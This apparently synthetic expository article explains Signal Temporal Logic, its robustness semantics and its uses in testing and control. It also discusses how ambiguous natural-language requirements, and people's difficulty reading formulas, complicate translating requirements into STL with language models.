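# Translating Natural-Language Requirements into Signal Temporal Logic with Language Models

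## What is Signal Temporal Logic, and what are its formulas used for?

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how measured quantities such as speed, pressure or distance must behave over time. It can express a requirement like "whenever the car exceeds 50 km/h, the engine speed must drop below 3000 revolutions per minute within two seconds" in a notation exact enough for a program to check. Engineers use STL formulas to monitor, test and control cars, robots and electronic circuits.

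System engineers usually write their requirements in natural language, as Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos note in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), and someone then has to translate them into formulas. This is slow and easy to get wrong, and in recent years researchers have begun using language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to do it. A translation is right only if the formula means what the engineer meant, and changing one number in an STL formula can turn a pass into a failure.

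### Systems, signals and predicates

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a language for cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes controlled by software. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) describes these systems as computational and physical components that interact with their environment through sensors and actuators. Examples include a car with its engine controller and a chemical plant.

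A signal is one measured quantity as a function of time. A trace is one recorded or simulated run of the system. It contains all the system's signals, so its value at each instant t is a list of real numbers, such as the speed, engine speed and pedal angle. A predicate is a condition on those numbers at a single instant, such as speed > 50. It may combine several signals, as long as it can be written as a comparison between a function of them and zero.

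STL theory usually treats time as continuous, but software often represents it as a sequence of samples. The numbers in a formula's time intervals may then count samples instead of seconds. *STLCG++* (2025), which presents a way of computing with STL formulas, uses this convention, so at ten samples per second, the interval [0,10] covers one second.

### The grammar and the three main operators

Predicates are the smallest formulas, and a short recursive grammar produces all the others:

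φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | G[a,b] φ | F[a,b] φ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

Here μ stands for any predicate, and ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The formula φ₁ → φ₂ ("if φ₁ then φ₂") is short for ¬φ₁ ∨ φ₂. A formula is true or false at an instant t of a trace, and the interval [a,b] is measured from that instant.

- G[a,b] φ, "always", is true at t when φ is true at every instant from t+a to t+b. Example: G[0,30](speed < 120), the speed stays below 120 for the first 30 seconds.
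- F[a,b] φ, "eventually", is true at t when φ is true at one or more instants from t+a to t+b. Example: F[0,60](pressure > 4), the pump brings the pressure above 4 bar at some point in the first minute.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, "until", is true at t when φ₂ is true at some instant t′ from t+a to t+b and φ₁ is true from t up to t′. Example: (altitude > 500) U[0,60] (gear > 0.9), the aircraft stays above 500 feet until its landing gear is more than 90% down, which happens within a minute.

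A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at time 0. Until is the basic operator of the three, and the other two can be defined from it. F φ means "true until φ", and G φ means ¬F¬φ, or that φ never fails.

"Until" requires φ₁ to hold from t onward, even when the interval for φ₂ opens later. Papers differ on whether φ₁ must hold at the end points, which are t itself and the instant t′ when φ₂ comes true. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* requires it at neither, while *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) requires it at both. An aircraft that reaches exactly 500 feet at the moment its gear passes the 90% mark satisfies the example under the first definition and violates it under the second.

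Because the grammar is recursive, operators can sit inside one another, and most of the difficulty of STL comes from this. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, give the case of a robot that detects an obstacle within 1 metre at some time in the first 60 seconds. It must move off, and within the next 50 seconds begin a spell of at least 30 seconds in which it stays 1.5 metres away or more:

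G[0,60]((d < 1) → F[0,50] G[0,30](d ≥ 1.5))

The 50 seconds start at the detection, and the 30 seconds start at an instant that satisfies F. A full verdict may therefore require 60 + 50 + 30 = 140 seconds of trace. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) defines the bound of a formula as this largest sum of nested upper limits.

### Looking back, and marking the instant of change

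Each of these operators has a counterpart that refers to the past. "Since", written φ₁ S[a,b] φ₂, is true at t if φ₂ was true at some instant between a and b time units before t and φ₁ has been true from then until t. "Once" and "historically" are the past versions of F and G. Once[0,5](temperature > 110) is true if the temperature exceeded 110 at some time in the last five seconds, and historically[0,10](rpm < 6000) is true if the engine stayed below 6000 rpm throughout the last ten seconds. Past operators are convenient for a program that monitors a running system because it already has the data it needs to evaluate them, whereas it may have to wait ten seconds to evaluate a formula about the next ten seconds. *RTAMT* (2020), a tool for such live monitoring, singles out two restricted forms of STL, one without "until" and one that allows it only with a finite interval.

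All the predicates so far are state conditions, true for as long as the quantity is in range. Requirements often concern events instead, the instants at which a condition becomes true or false. Maler and Ničković write these as rise and fall and define them from the operators already in the language:

rise φ = (φ ∧ (¬φ S true)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ (φ U true))

Rise means that φ is true now and was false just before, or that φ is false now and is true just after. The definition needs the versions of S and U that exclude the present instant. Fall is the same with φ and ¬φ exchanged. The published formula for fall joins its two halves with "and", but it should have "or", by symmetry with rise. As written, it requires φ to be true and false at once, so no trace can satisfy it.

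A formula's meaning depends on whether its condition is a state or an event. Dokhanchi and colleagues discuss the formula G[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,40](rpm > 4000)), which they paraphrase as applying whenever the speed "goes over" 100. Suppose the speed is above 100 from second 5 to second 20. The condition speed > 100 is a state, so the 40-second requirement restarts at every instant in that period, and the engine must stay above 4000 rpm until second 60. If the condition were the event rise(speed > 100), the requirement would start only once, at second 5, and end at second 45.

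Maler and Ničković's leading example, a stabilisation property for a circuit, includes an event, the rise of a trigger. A signal x must always stay between −6 and 6, and when the trigger rises, x must enter the range −1 to 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

### What STL adds to older temporal logics

Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* traces STL back through a series of extensions to Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL can express the order in which true-or-false propositions hold, but not how much time passes between them. For example, the formula G(request → F grant) means that a grant follows every request, whether a millisecond or a year later.

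Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators, so G(request → F[0,2] grant) requires every request to be granted within two time units. A variant, Metric Interval Temporal Logic (MITL), excludes intervals that consist of a single point. In both logics, request and grant are still true-or-false propositions.

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced Signal Temporal Logic in 2004 to check simulation traces of continuous systems. They took a bounded part of MITL and replaced its propositions with numerical predicates. The same requirement can then refer directly to measured signals, as in this formula used by Ferrère and colleagues: G((req ≥ 4) → F[0,2](gnt ≥ 4)).

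An STL formula can always be turned into an MITL formula with the same verdict on every trace by naming each predicate and treating the name as a proposition. Dokhanchi and colleagues do this to reuse MITL tools, but find that it loses the implications between predicates. Speed > 100 implies speed > 80, for example, but two independent propositions have no such connection. Unless someone restores it, a program that looks for logical faults in the formula will miss some of them.

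An STL predicate compares values at one instant, so it cannot directly compare the speed now with the speed a second ago. Engineers work around this limit by adding a signal. For example, one automotive requirement applies after a sudden press of the accelerator. Ferrère and colleagues detect the press by comparing the pedal signal with a copy of itself shifted by a tenth of a second.

### Robustness: by how much a trace passes or fails

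The numbers in the predicates also make it possible to measure how strongly a signal satisfies or violates a formula. With a true-or-false verdict, a value just above c and a value far above it both simply violate x ≤ c, but the difference matters a great deal in a noisy system or a simulation built on estimates. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed a numerical measure based, roughly, on the distance from the observed signal to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. Donzé and Maler restate it for STL as a recursive definition that follows the grammar's structure.

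| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| speed > 50 | speed − 50 |
| rpm < 3000 | 3000 − rpm |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of the two values |
| φ₁ → φ₂ | the larger of −(robustness of φ₁) and the robustness of φ₂ |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ from t+a to t+b |
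| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | for each t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smaller of φ₂ at t′ and the lowest value of φ₁ before t′; the result is the largest of these |

A positive robustness value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. This works because "and" and "always" take the smallest of several values, which is positive exactly when all of them are, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest, which is positive exactly when at least one is. A value of zero does not settle whether the trace satisfies the formula. Donzé and Maler also show that the verdict stays the same for any other trace on which the quantity inside each predicate differs by less than the absolute value of the robustness at every instant.

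Take the requirement about the car from the beginning, checked at five starting instants:

G[0,4](speed > 50 → F[0,2](rpm < 3000))

Fang and colleagues quote a close variant of it from a standard test problem, an automatic transmission. Suppose a trace has one sample per second from t = 0 to t = 6. The last two columns give the robustness of the part in brackets, first with the original two-second limit and then with a one-second limit.

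| t | speed | rpm | 50 − speed | 3000 − rpm | with F[0,2] | with F[0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2500 | 10 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 55 | 3400 | −5 | −400 | 100 | −5 |
| 2 | 60 | 3300 | −10 | −300 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 58 | 2900 | −8 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 4 | 45 | 2800 | 5 | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| 5 | 40 | 2700 | 10 | 300 | | |
| 6 | 40 | 2600 | 10 | 400 | | |

G returns the lowest score of any row, which here is the score at t = 1. The speed in that row is 55, so the condition before the arrow is true and its negation scores 50 − 55 = −5. F[0,2] takes the largest value of 3000 − rpm at t = 1, 2 and 3. Those values are −400, −300 and 100, so it returns 100. The implication takes the larger of −5 and 100, so G returns +100 and the trace passes.

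With F[0,1], only t = 1 and t = 2 count, and the largest value is −300. The implication now takes the larger of −5 and −300, which is −5. That is the lowest value in the column, so G returns −5 and the trace fails. Changing one bound in the formula from 2 to 1 reversed the verdict, even though the car did the same thing in both cases.

The +100 is in revolutions per minute, while the −5 is in kilometres per hour because it comes from the speed. The −5 measures how far the car was from not triggering the requirement at t = 1. It doesn't mean the engine nearly met the requirement, as the engine was still 300 revolutions per minute too fast at the one-second limit. Ferrère and colleagues describe the same effect in the request-and-grant formula, where the grant signal falls 3 units short of its threshold, yet the robustness is −1 because the request was only 1 unit above its threshold.

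Changing a signal's units also changes the robustness value. If we measure engine speed in revolutions per hour instead of per minute and convert the threshold to match, the +100 becomes +6000, while the −5 stays the same. The signs don't change, so the verdicts don't either, but comparing the sizes of two robustness values makes sense only when both come from the same kind of quantity.

The +100 also doesn't measure timing. After t = 1, the engine dropped below 3000 only at t = 3, the last instant allowed, and a delay of one more second would have been a violation. Donzé and Maler discuss this weakness and define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

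### What engineers do with a formula

The three main uses of STL all start from a finished formula, which may be wrong. Dokhanchi and colleagues surveyed people with a working knowledge of temporal logic. One requirement in the survey was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed v would go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One respondent wrote F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100)), using "implies" where the requirement needs "and".

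This formula is true of every trace. If v is at or below 100 at any instant in the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the implication is true at that instant because its condition is false, and F needs only one such instant. Otherwise, v is above 100 throughout, and the formula is true at time 0. Rereading is a weak safeguard against such mistakes, since *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found that people judge STL formulas poorly.

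Monitoring is the simplest use. A program takes a trace and a formula and computes the verdict or the robustness, starting with the predicates and working up to the whole formula. The system can be a black box. Maler and Ničković built such a tool and applied it to memory circuits. They note that monitoring catches faults in the runs it examines but does not prove a design correct. The program also has no access to the English sentence or the engineer's intention, and it passes every run when given the survey answer as its formula.

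A simulation can satisfy a correct formula without testing the requirement. In one simulation by Ferrère and colleagues, the requirement applied only after a pedal step of more than 10 degrees, but the largest step in the test was 9.95 degrees. The requirement never applied, yet the robustness was 0.08, and a positive value counts as a pass.

Falsification uses monitoring to search for failures. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. An optimiser proposes an input, such as a pattern of throttle and braking, and a simulator produces the resulting trace. The optimiser uses the trace's robustness to choose the next input, aiming for lower robustness each time. The loop ends when the robustness turns negative or the allotted simulations run out.

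Mixing units is a serious problem here because engine values in the thousands can mask speed values in the tens. When Ferrère and colleagues expressed a pedal angle in revolutions instead of degrees, which leaves the requirement unchanged, a search that had succeeded before stayed at a robustness of 0.028 for all 100 attempts. A measure based only on the system's outputs led to a violation after 88 attempts. Zhang and colleagues instead let a learning algorithm choose which half of the formula to target, and *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) rescales each value by the range of the predicate that produced it.

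None of these remedies helps when the formula is wrong, because the formula defines what counts as a failure. If it is too strict, the search returns "violations" that are acceptable behaviour, and an engineer who looks at them may become suspicious. If it is too weak, the search finds nothing, which is also what happens when the system works correctly. A search against the survey answer would use up any budget without finding a violation. Dokhanchi and colleagues warn of this outcome, in which a system passes an incorrect requirement and gives a false sense of correctness.

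Controller synthesis uses the formula to produce behaviour. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) converts a formula into mixed-integer linear constraints, which are linear inequalities where some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for control inputs that meet all the constraints and, if possible, maximise robustness. In model predictive control, the controller plans a limited time ahead, applies the start of the plan and then plans again. The paper tests the method on simplified models of a small electricity grid and of a building's heating and ventilation. More recently, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses solvers that handle logic and arithmetic together.

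When a solver plans from a formula, a mistake in the formula becomes a mistake in what the machine does, and a better solver carries out that mistake more faithfully. Fushimi and colleagues give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which is ambiguous in English. If the formula applies the avoidance only to C, a planner may send the robot through A to reach B, and the solver will report success because the plan satisfies the formula.

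## What does a plain-language requirement leave undecided?

An STL formula must state each signal, number and time interval explicitly, but an ordinary sentence rarely supplies them all. The person or language model writing the formula therefore has to choose which signal a word refers to, which threshold and unit apply, whether a condition is a state or an event, and when each time window starts. That person or model also has to decide whether something must hold at some point in the window or throughout it, which parts of the sentence a condition governs, how long the rule applies, and what the requirement's author took for granted.

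### Signals, thresholds and units

In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues (2021) examined 41 requirements for the part of a satellite that controls its orientation. The satellite's simulator has separate signals for its real, estimated, measured and target angular velocity. If an engineer writes only that "the angular velocity must not exceed 1.5 degrees per second", the requirement could refer to any of the four, and the choice can change whether it is met. For example, sensor noise can push the measured value over the limit while the real one stays below it.

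Even when a requirement's meaning is clear, it may not give the exact signal name that the formula needs. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a translation system and a test collection, describes a requirement about "rotational speed" whose reference formula uses the signal `rpm`. A person would accept `rotational_speed` as a translation, but a monitoring program would find no signal of that name in the trace.

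The translation must convert a requirement's units when the signal uses different ones. In the examples of Ye and colleagues, 10,000 feet becomes 3048 metres, 200 knots becomes 102.89 metres per second, and "half an hour" becomes 1800 seconds. This arithmetic is routine, but it still goes wrong. Under one requirement in their collection, the tip of a robot arm must stay within 5 centimetres of a target whose coordinates are in millimetres. The reference formula allows only 5 millimetres either way along each axis, an error that Ye and colleagues report themselves.

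Some requirements include conditions with no number to convert. In another of their examples, the system must have a history of stable voltage if the current "surges past 75 amperes". To write this in STL, someone has to decide which voltages count as stable and how many seconds to look back.

### Events, time windows and scope

The word "becomes" usually marks an event. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021), an early system for translating English into STL, uses rise for a signal that "is detected to become equal to 0". Verbs of motion are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues treat "rises above", "drops below" and "surges past" as state conditions unless the requirement explicitly describes a change from false to true, so their formula for the current uses current > 75 without rise. This is one dataset's convention, and many readers would take "surges past" to mean the moment of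 crossing. Two teams with different conventions could write different formulas for the same sentence and each mark the other's as wrong.

Time windows can also be ambiguous. In the obstacle example by Fang and colleagues, the robot has to stay away "for at least 30 consecutive seconds within the next 50 seconds". Their formula uses F[0,50] G[0,30], which allows the 30 seconds to end as late as second 80. If the whole period has to fit inside the 50 seconds, the formula should use F[0,20] G[0,30]. They also translate "the rpm should be below 3000 in three time units" with F[1,3], which excludes the instant of the trigger, while F[0,3] would include it. The phrase "in three time units" could also mean exactly three units later.

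Wording that avoids these problems tends to be stiff. For example, He et al. write "at a time point starting after at most 100 time units" to make clear that the window limits when the spell starts.

The word "within" also leaves open how long a condition must hold once it is met. One satellite requirement is that the pointing error must be less than 2 degrees within 180 seconds of a command. The formula F[0,180](error < 2) is true even if the error drops below 2 degrees only for an instant. An engineer who needs the satellite to stay pointed at something would want a G inside the F, and would have to specify how long the error must stay below 2 degrees.

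Another requirement from the same set covers the satellite's safe mode, in which the difference between two signals must equal 0 within 10,799 seconds. He and colleagues list a formula from the literature with the same mode, signals and time limit:

G(mode = SM → P U[0,10799] ¬P)

Here P means the difference is 0. The formula can be true only if the difference is *not* 0 at some instant in that period, which is nearly the opposite of the English requirement.

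Scope matters whenever a sentence has more than one part. Ye and colleagues give the example of an antenna manoeuvre lasting 120 seconds. The requirement limits the pitch to less than 1.2 degrees and adds that a pitch above 0.8 degrees has to drop below 0.5 within 15 seconds. "During the manoeuvre" governs both parts:

G[0,120]((pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5)))

If the bracket after G ("always") closes too early, the formula checks the second part only at time 0. A pitch that reaches 1 degree at second 40 and stays there would then pass. Readers can settle the scope here by common sense, but they can't tell whether "while avoiding A" applies to both options or only to C in "reach B or reach C while avoiding A".

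Nested conditions are another source of ambiguity. The satellite's 180-second limit applies only in one operating mode, after a command to the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. If the satellite leaves that mode 60 seconds after the command, it is unclear whether the limit still applies.

A requirement may also not say when it stops applying. Boufaied and colleagues assume that a requirement "starting from 2000 s" applies until the end of the signal. That works for a finished recording, but when a program monitors a satellite in flight, the signal has no end point yet.

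### One requirement and three formulas

Several of these choices meet in a short requirement for a relief valve, which releases pressure from a tank or pipe:

"When pressure rises above 8 bar, the relief valve must open within 2 seconds and stay open for 10 seconds."

Here are three possible translations, each covering triggers in the first 30 seconds. The predicate "open" could mean, for example, a valve position above 90%.

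- A: G[0,30](p > 8 → F[0,2] G[0,10] open)
- B: G[0,30](rise(p > 8) → F[0,2] G[0,10] open)
- C: G[0,30](p > 8 → (F[0,2] open ∧ G[0,10] open))

Suppose the pressure is above 8 bar from second 5 to second 30 and at no other time. In the first run, the valve is open from second 6.5 to second 20.

**Formula A fails in this run.** It requires a ten-second open spell to begin between t and t+2 for every instant t from 5 to 30. The valve opens at 6.5 and closes at 20, so such a spell can begin only between 6.5 and 10. The spell that begins at 6.5 meets the requirement at t = 5. At t = 11, the spell would have to begin between 11 and 13, so the valve would have to stay open until at least 21.

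**Formula B holds.** The pressure crosses 8 bar only once, at t = 5. The valve's open period has to begin between t = 5 and t = 7, and the valve is open from t = 6.5 to t = 16.5.

Formula C fails. At t = 5, F[0,2] open is true because the valve opens at 6.5. But G[0,10] open requires the valve to be open from 5 to 15, and it is still closed at 5.

In the second run, the valve opens at 6.5 again but stays open until 45. A ten-second spell can now begin at any time from 6.5 to 35. For t between 5 and 6.5, the spell that begins at 6.5 is within the two-second limit. For t from 6.5 to 30, a spell can begin at t itself, so formula A holds. B holds for the same reason as before, and C again fails at t = 5.

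| Formula | Valve open 6.5–20 s | Valve open 6.5–45 s |
|---|---|---|
| A | fails, for example at t = 11 | holds |
| B | holds | holds |
| C | fails at t = 5 | fails at t = 5 |

C is a bad translation because it loses the two-second allowance. If the valve is open for the next ten seconds, it must be open at some time in the next two, so the F part adds nothing.

The choice between A and B is harder. B is closer to the wording, but it would let the valve close at time 16.5, when the pressure will stay above 8 bar for another 13.5 seconds. A keeps the valve open for as long as the pressure is high and for at least ten seconds afterwards, which may be what a safety engineer wants. B also doesn't require the valve to open if the pressure is 9 bar at time 0 and stays there, because the pressure never crosses the threshold.

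All three formulas treat "for 10 seconds" as a minimum. If the phrase means exactly 10 seconds, the valve stayed open too long in both runs.

### Does "when" also mean "only when"?

A valve that is stuck open for the whole run satisfies A, B and C. The engineer presumably assumed that the valve would otherwise be closed, but none of the formulas requires this.

People disagree about whether a conditional requirement implies that the consequence does not occur if the condition does not occur. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini et al., 2021) surveyed 104 people who work with requirements, most of them in Germany and few of them native English speakers. The participants read 12 conditional sentences and said what happens if the condition in each does not occur. Of their answers, 51% were that the sentence leaves this undefined, 46.9% that the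 consequence does not occur either, and 2.1% that it occurs anyway.

People disagreed even when they knew the system. For sentences about an automatic car door, which the researchers expected everyone to understand, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as necessary. For aerospace sentences, 53.1% treated it as not necessary.

The second question was when the consequence occurs. Participants mostly agreed that "while" means at the same time, but they disagreed about "when". For one sentence with "when", 34 people chose "simultaneously", 43 "immediately after" and 19 "at some indefinite point after". A deadline such as "within 2 seconds" would settle part of this disagreement, but not whether the condition is necessary.

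The "only when" reading is also hard to formalise. Fischbach and colleagues write it in LTL as a rule that whenever the condition is false, the consequence never occurs from then on. Applied to the valve, this rule would forbid it from ever opening, because the pressure is below 8 bar at time 0. The formula G(open → once[0,12] rise(p > 8)) is closer to the intention. It allows the valve to be open only if the pressure rose above 8 bar in the last 12 seconds, but both runs above violate it because the valve is still open more than 12 seconds after the rise.

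### When the trigger never occurs

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, and is then said to hold vacuously. If the pressure never goes above 8 bar, all three valve formulas are true, even if the valve has rusted shut. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition of this problem to Beatty and Bryant (1994), who called it antecedent failure.

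Dokhanchi and colleagues give a simple check for vacuous passes when a requirement says that a request must lead to a response. They test the trace against a second formula, which holds only if the request never occurs. For G[0,5](req → F[0,10] ack), the second formula is G[0,5] ¬req. If the trace satisfies it, the original requirement passed vacuously, as in the simulation described earlier, where the largest pedal step was slightly too small to trigger the requirement.

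A vacuous pass can also reveal a wrong choice in the translation. Suppose the threshold is 8 bar but the pressure signal is in megapascals, and the translator writes p > 8 instead of p > 0.8. The formula then applies only above 80 bar. If the pressure never gets that high, every run passes, and the check by Dokhanchi and colleagues shows that the rule never applied.

### Requirements about the shape of a signal

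Some requirements are hard to translate because STL cannot express them well. Boufaied and colleagues classified the properties that engineers require of signals and compared how well several logics can express each type. The table gives the main results for STL.

| Kind of property | Example | Can STL express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data assertion | the value stays below 3 from second 2 to second 6 | yes |
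| Spike | a brief jump of limited height and width | not with limits on height, slope or width |
| Oscillation | a repeated swing with a period under 20 seconds | the period, if the swing is regular and its period known; not the amplitude |
| Functional relationship | two signals always differ by 1 | yes, if the difference is available as a signal |
| Order relationship | one event follows another within 10 seconds | yes, if STL can express both events |
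| Rise time | the signal reaches its target within 8 seconds | yes, unless it must climb steadily |
| Overshoot | the signal exceeds its target by at most 2 | yes, with the same exception |

The main obstacle is that each predicate can refer to only a single instant. The height of a spike is the difference between its peak and the low points on either side, which occur at different times. STL cannot store the value at the low point and use it later.

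Engineers can get part of the way by adding the signal's rate of change, s′, as another signal. Boufaied and colleagues consider a requirement for a spike at most 20 time units wide and more than 2 units high. An existing definition of a spike uses the ratio of height to width, here 2/20 = 0.1, and gives this formula:

F(s′ > 0.1 ∧ F[0,20](s′ < −0.1))

One formula for a spike requires the signal to rise faster than 0.1 per time unit and then fall faster than 0.1 within 20 units. A small, steep bump meets these conditions, so the formula also accepts spikes that are too low. There is no standard definition of a spike, as earlier work used 16 different features to detect them. He et al. found that some publications write spike(x) in a formula without defining it, which leaves whoever implements the monitor to decide what counts as a spike.

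Damped oscillation, in which each swing is smaller than the last, presents the same problem. *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (2012) shows that STL can describe one particular damped curve by listing its 15 peaks and troughs in order, but cannot express damping in general. The paper therefore introduces STL*, which extends STL with an operator that "freezes" a signal's value so that the formula can refer to it later.

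STL can express simple limits on rise time and overshoot, but the formulas are awkward. Boufaied and colleagues give an example in which a signal s, after a command, may exceed its target of 1 by at most 2 during the first six time units after reaching it. In STL, this could be:

G(rise(command > 1) → F(rise(s ≥ 1) ∧ G[0,6](s ≤ 3)))

The target is a fixed number in the formula, and the trigger is a sudden change in the command. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) found in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* that STL templates for such requirements work only when the desired value changes in steps. If it changes gradually, as in most applications, no step triggers the rule. They propose a language that also describes how strongly a signal varies at different frequencies, where an oscillation appears as a peak.

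Boufaied and colleagues could express every kind of property in their taxonomy in Signal First-Order Logic, which is more expressive than STL, but checking its formulas takes far more computation, and they found no tool that did so. The limits of STL mattered little for their satellite, because only four of its 41 requirements involved a spike, an oscillation or a steady fall. A system with more demanding control requirements could have many more.

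### Ambiguity and missing information

Some of the open questions are ambiguities, where a sentence has several readings and its author can say which one they meant. For example, the engineer who wrote the valve requirement can say whether the valve may close while the pressure is still high, which decides between A and B. In *Automatic Extraction and Formalization of Temporal Requirements from Text*, Barrientos, Winter and Rinderle-Ma list support for multiple interpretations as one of four principles of good formalisation. Some translation methods keep several readings until a person chooses one.

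A requirement can also leave out information that no reading of it supplies. The valve requirement does not name the pressure signal or give the valve position that counts as open. Someone has to find these in the system's documentation or decide them. One satellite requirement originally limited the "stabilization time" of the pointing error. Boufaied and colleagues needed a domain expert to turn it into a rule that the error must be below 2 degrees from second 2000 onwards.

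Another of the satellite requirements limits the pointing error at 2000 seconds to between 0° and δ° but gives no value for δ. A translator can keep δ as a parameter or ask for its value. If it guesses a number instead, the formula will look just like one whose numbers all came from the engineer.

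## Can people write and check these formulas reliably?

Experiments suggest that people are less able to read and check temporal logic formulas than much of the research assumes. A guessed number does no harm if the engineer who reviews the formula notices it, and many proposals for using language models rely on such a reviewer. Many papers on temporal logic also call its formulas "interpretable", meaning roughly that people can read them and know what the system will do.

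### Judging what a formula allows

Siu and colleagues first checked the evidence for these claims. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that presented formal specifications as something people can interpret. Only three cited social-science research to support their approach, and none of the 25 tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the formulas.

They then ran their own test with 62 participants from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to specify and check systems. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case showed the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of STL constraints on the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one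 of three answers: every plan that satisfies the constraints wins, some plan that satisfies them loses, or no plan can satisfy them.

A small invented case shows why this is hard. Suppose a blue player starts at home, there are no red players, and the constraint is:

F[0,10](at flag) ∧ F[0,20](at home)

A player who walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the formula, because being at home at time 0 already makes the second half true. Blue can therefore lose, even though it is easy to read the formula as requiring the player to fetch the flag and come back. The formula F[0,10](at flag ∧ F[0,10](at home)) does require the return, because its second window starts when the player is at the flag.

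On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. However, the constraints guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Many participants leaned towards answering that the constraints guaranteed a win. They were usually right when the constraints did guarantee one and usually wrong when the constraints allowed a loss. Both effects were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that people stop after finding one winning plan, although the question is about all plans. A reviewer with this habit would tend to miss formulas that are too weak, such as the survey answer described earlier, which every trace satisfies.

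Participants' confidence barely predicted whether their answers were correct. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Experience and plainer wording

Thirteen of the participants rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or higher on a five-point scale. The researchers lowered some ratings when a participant's explanation showed that they had misunderstood the term. Greater familiarity went with higher scores, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores within the familiar group varied widely. These 13 people were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. This is worrying for anyone who plans to use experts as reviewers, though the group was small.

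The experiment also compared three ways of presenting the constraints: as an ordinary formula, as indented English text with words in place of the symbols, and as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The text followed the formula piece by piece, and a more natural paraphrase, like those back-translation aims for, might still work better.

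Siu and colleagues describe older experiments by Rick Vinter and others with Z, another formal specification language. Computer scientists trained in Z often judged specifications by the habits of everyday language instead of by logic, especially when the specifications referred to familiar real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

### Does it help to show one's work?

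In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Siu and a different group of colleagues (Hurley, Paleja et al., 2024) then tried to make people better at the task. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. Each participant judged ten sets of constraints, written with words such as "always" and "eventually", and this time chose between only two answers, that the constraints guaranteed a win or that they didn't.

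One group simply answered. The other two first had to draw paths on the map that satisfied the constraints. They had to draw three winning paths before answering that the constraints guaranteed a win, or one losing path before answering that they did not. For one of these two groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the constraints.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
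| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. This is not clearly better than the 45% in the first experiment, which offered three answers. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The method took longer, but it may have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect, since each group had only 13 to 15 members after the researchers excluded people who had given up.

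Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the constraints they were meant to satisfy. But when the constraints allowed a loss, people who missed this were more likely than those who noticed it to have drawn paths that satisfied the constraints. It is easy to take three valid winning paths as proof that every valid path wins. One participant had a better method: imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the constraints would stop it.

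The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between constraints that guaranteed a win and those that did not. Siu and colleagues found signs of a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from a study of LTL, but the low accuracy is still better established than the bias.

### Writing formulas is harder than reading them

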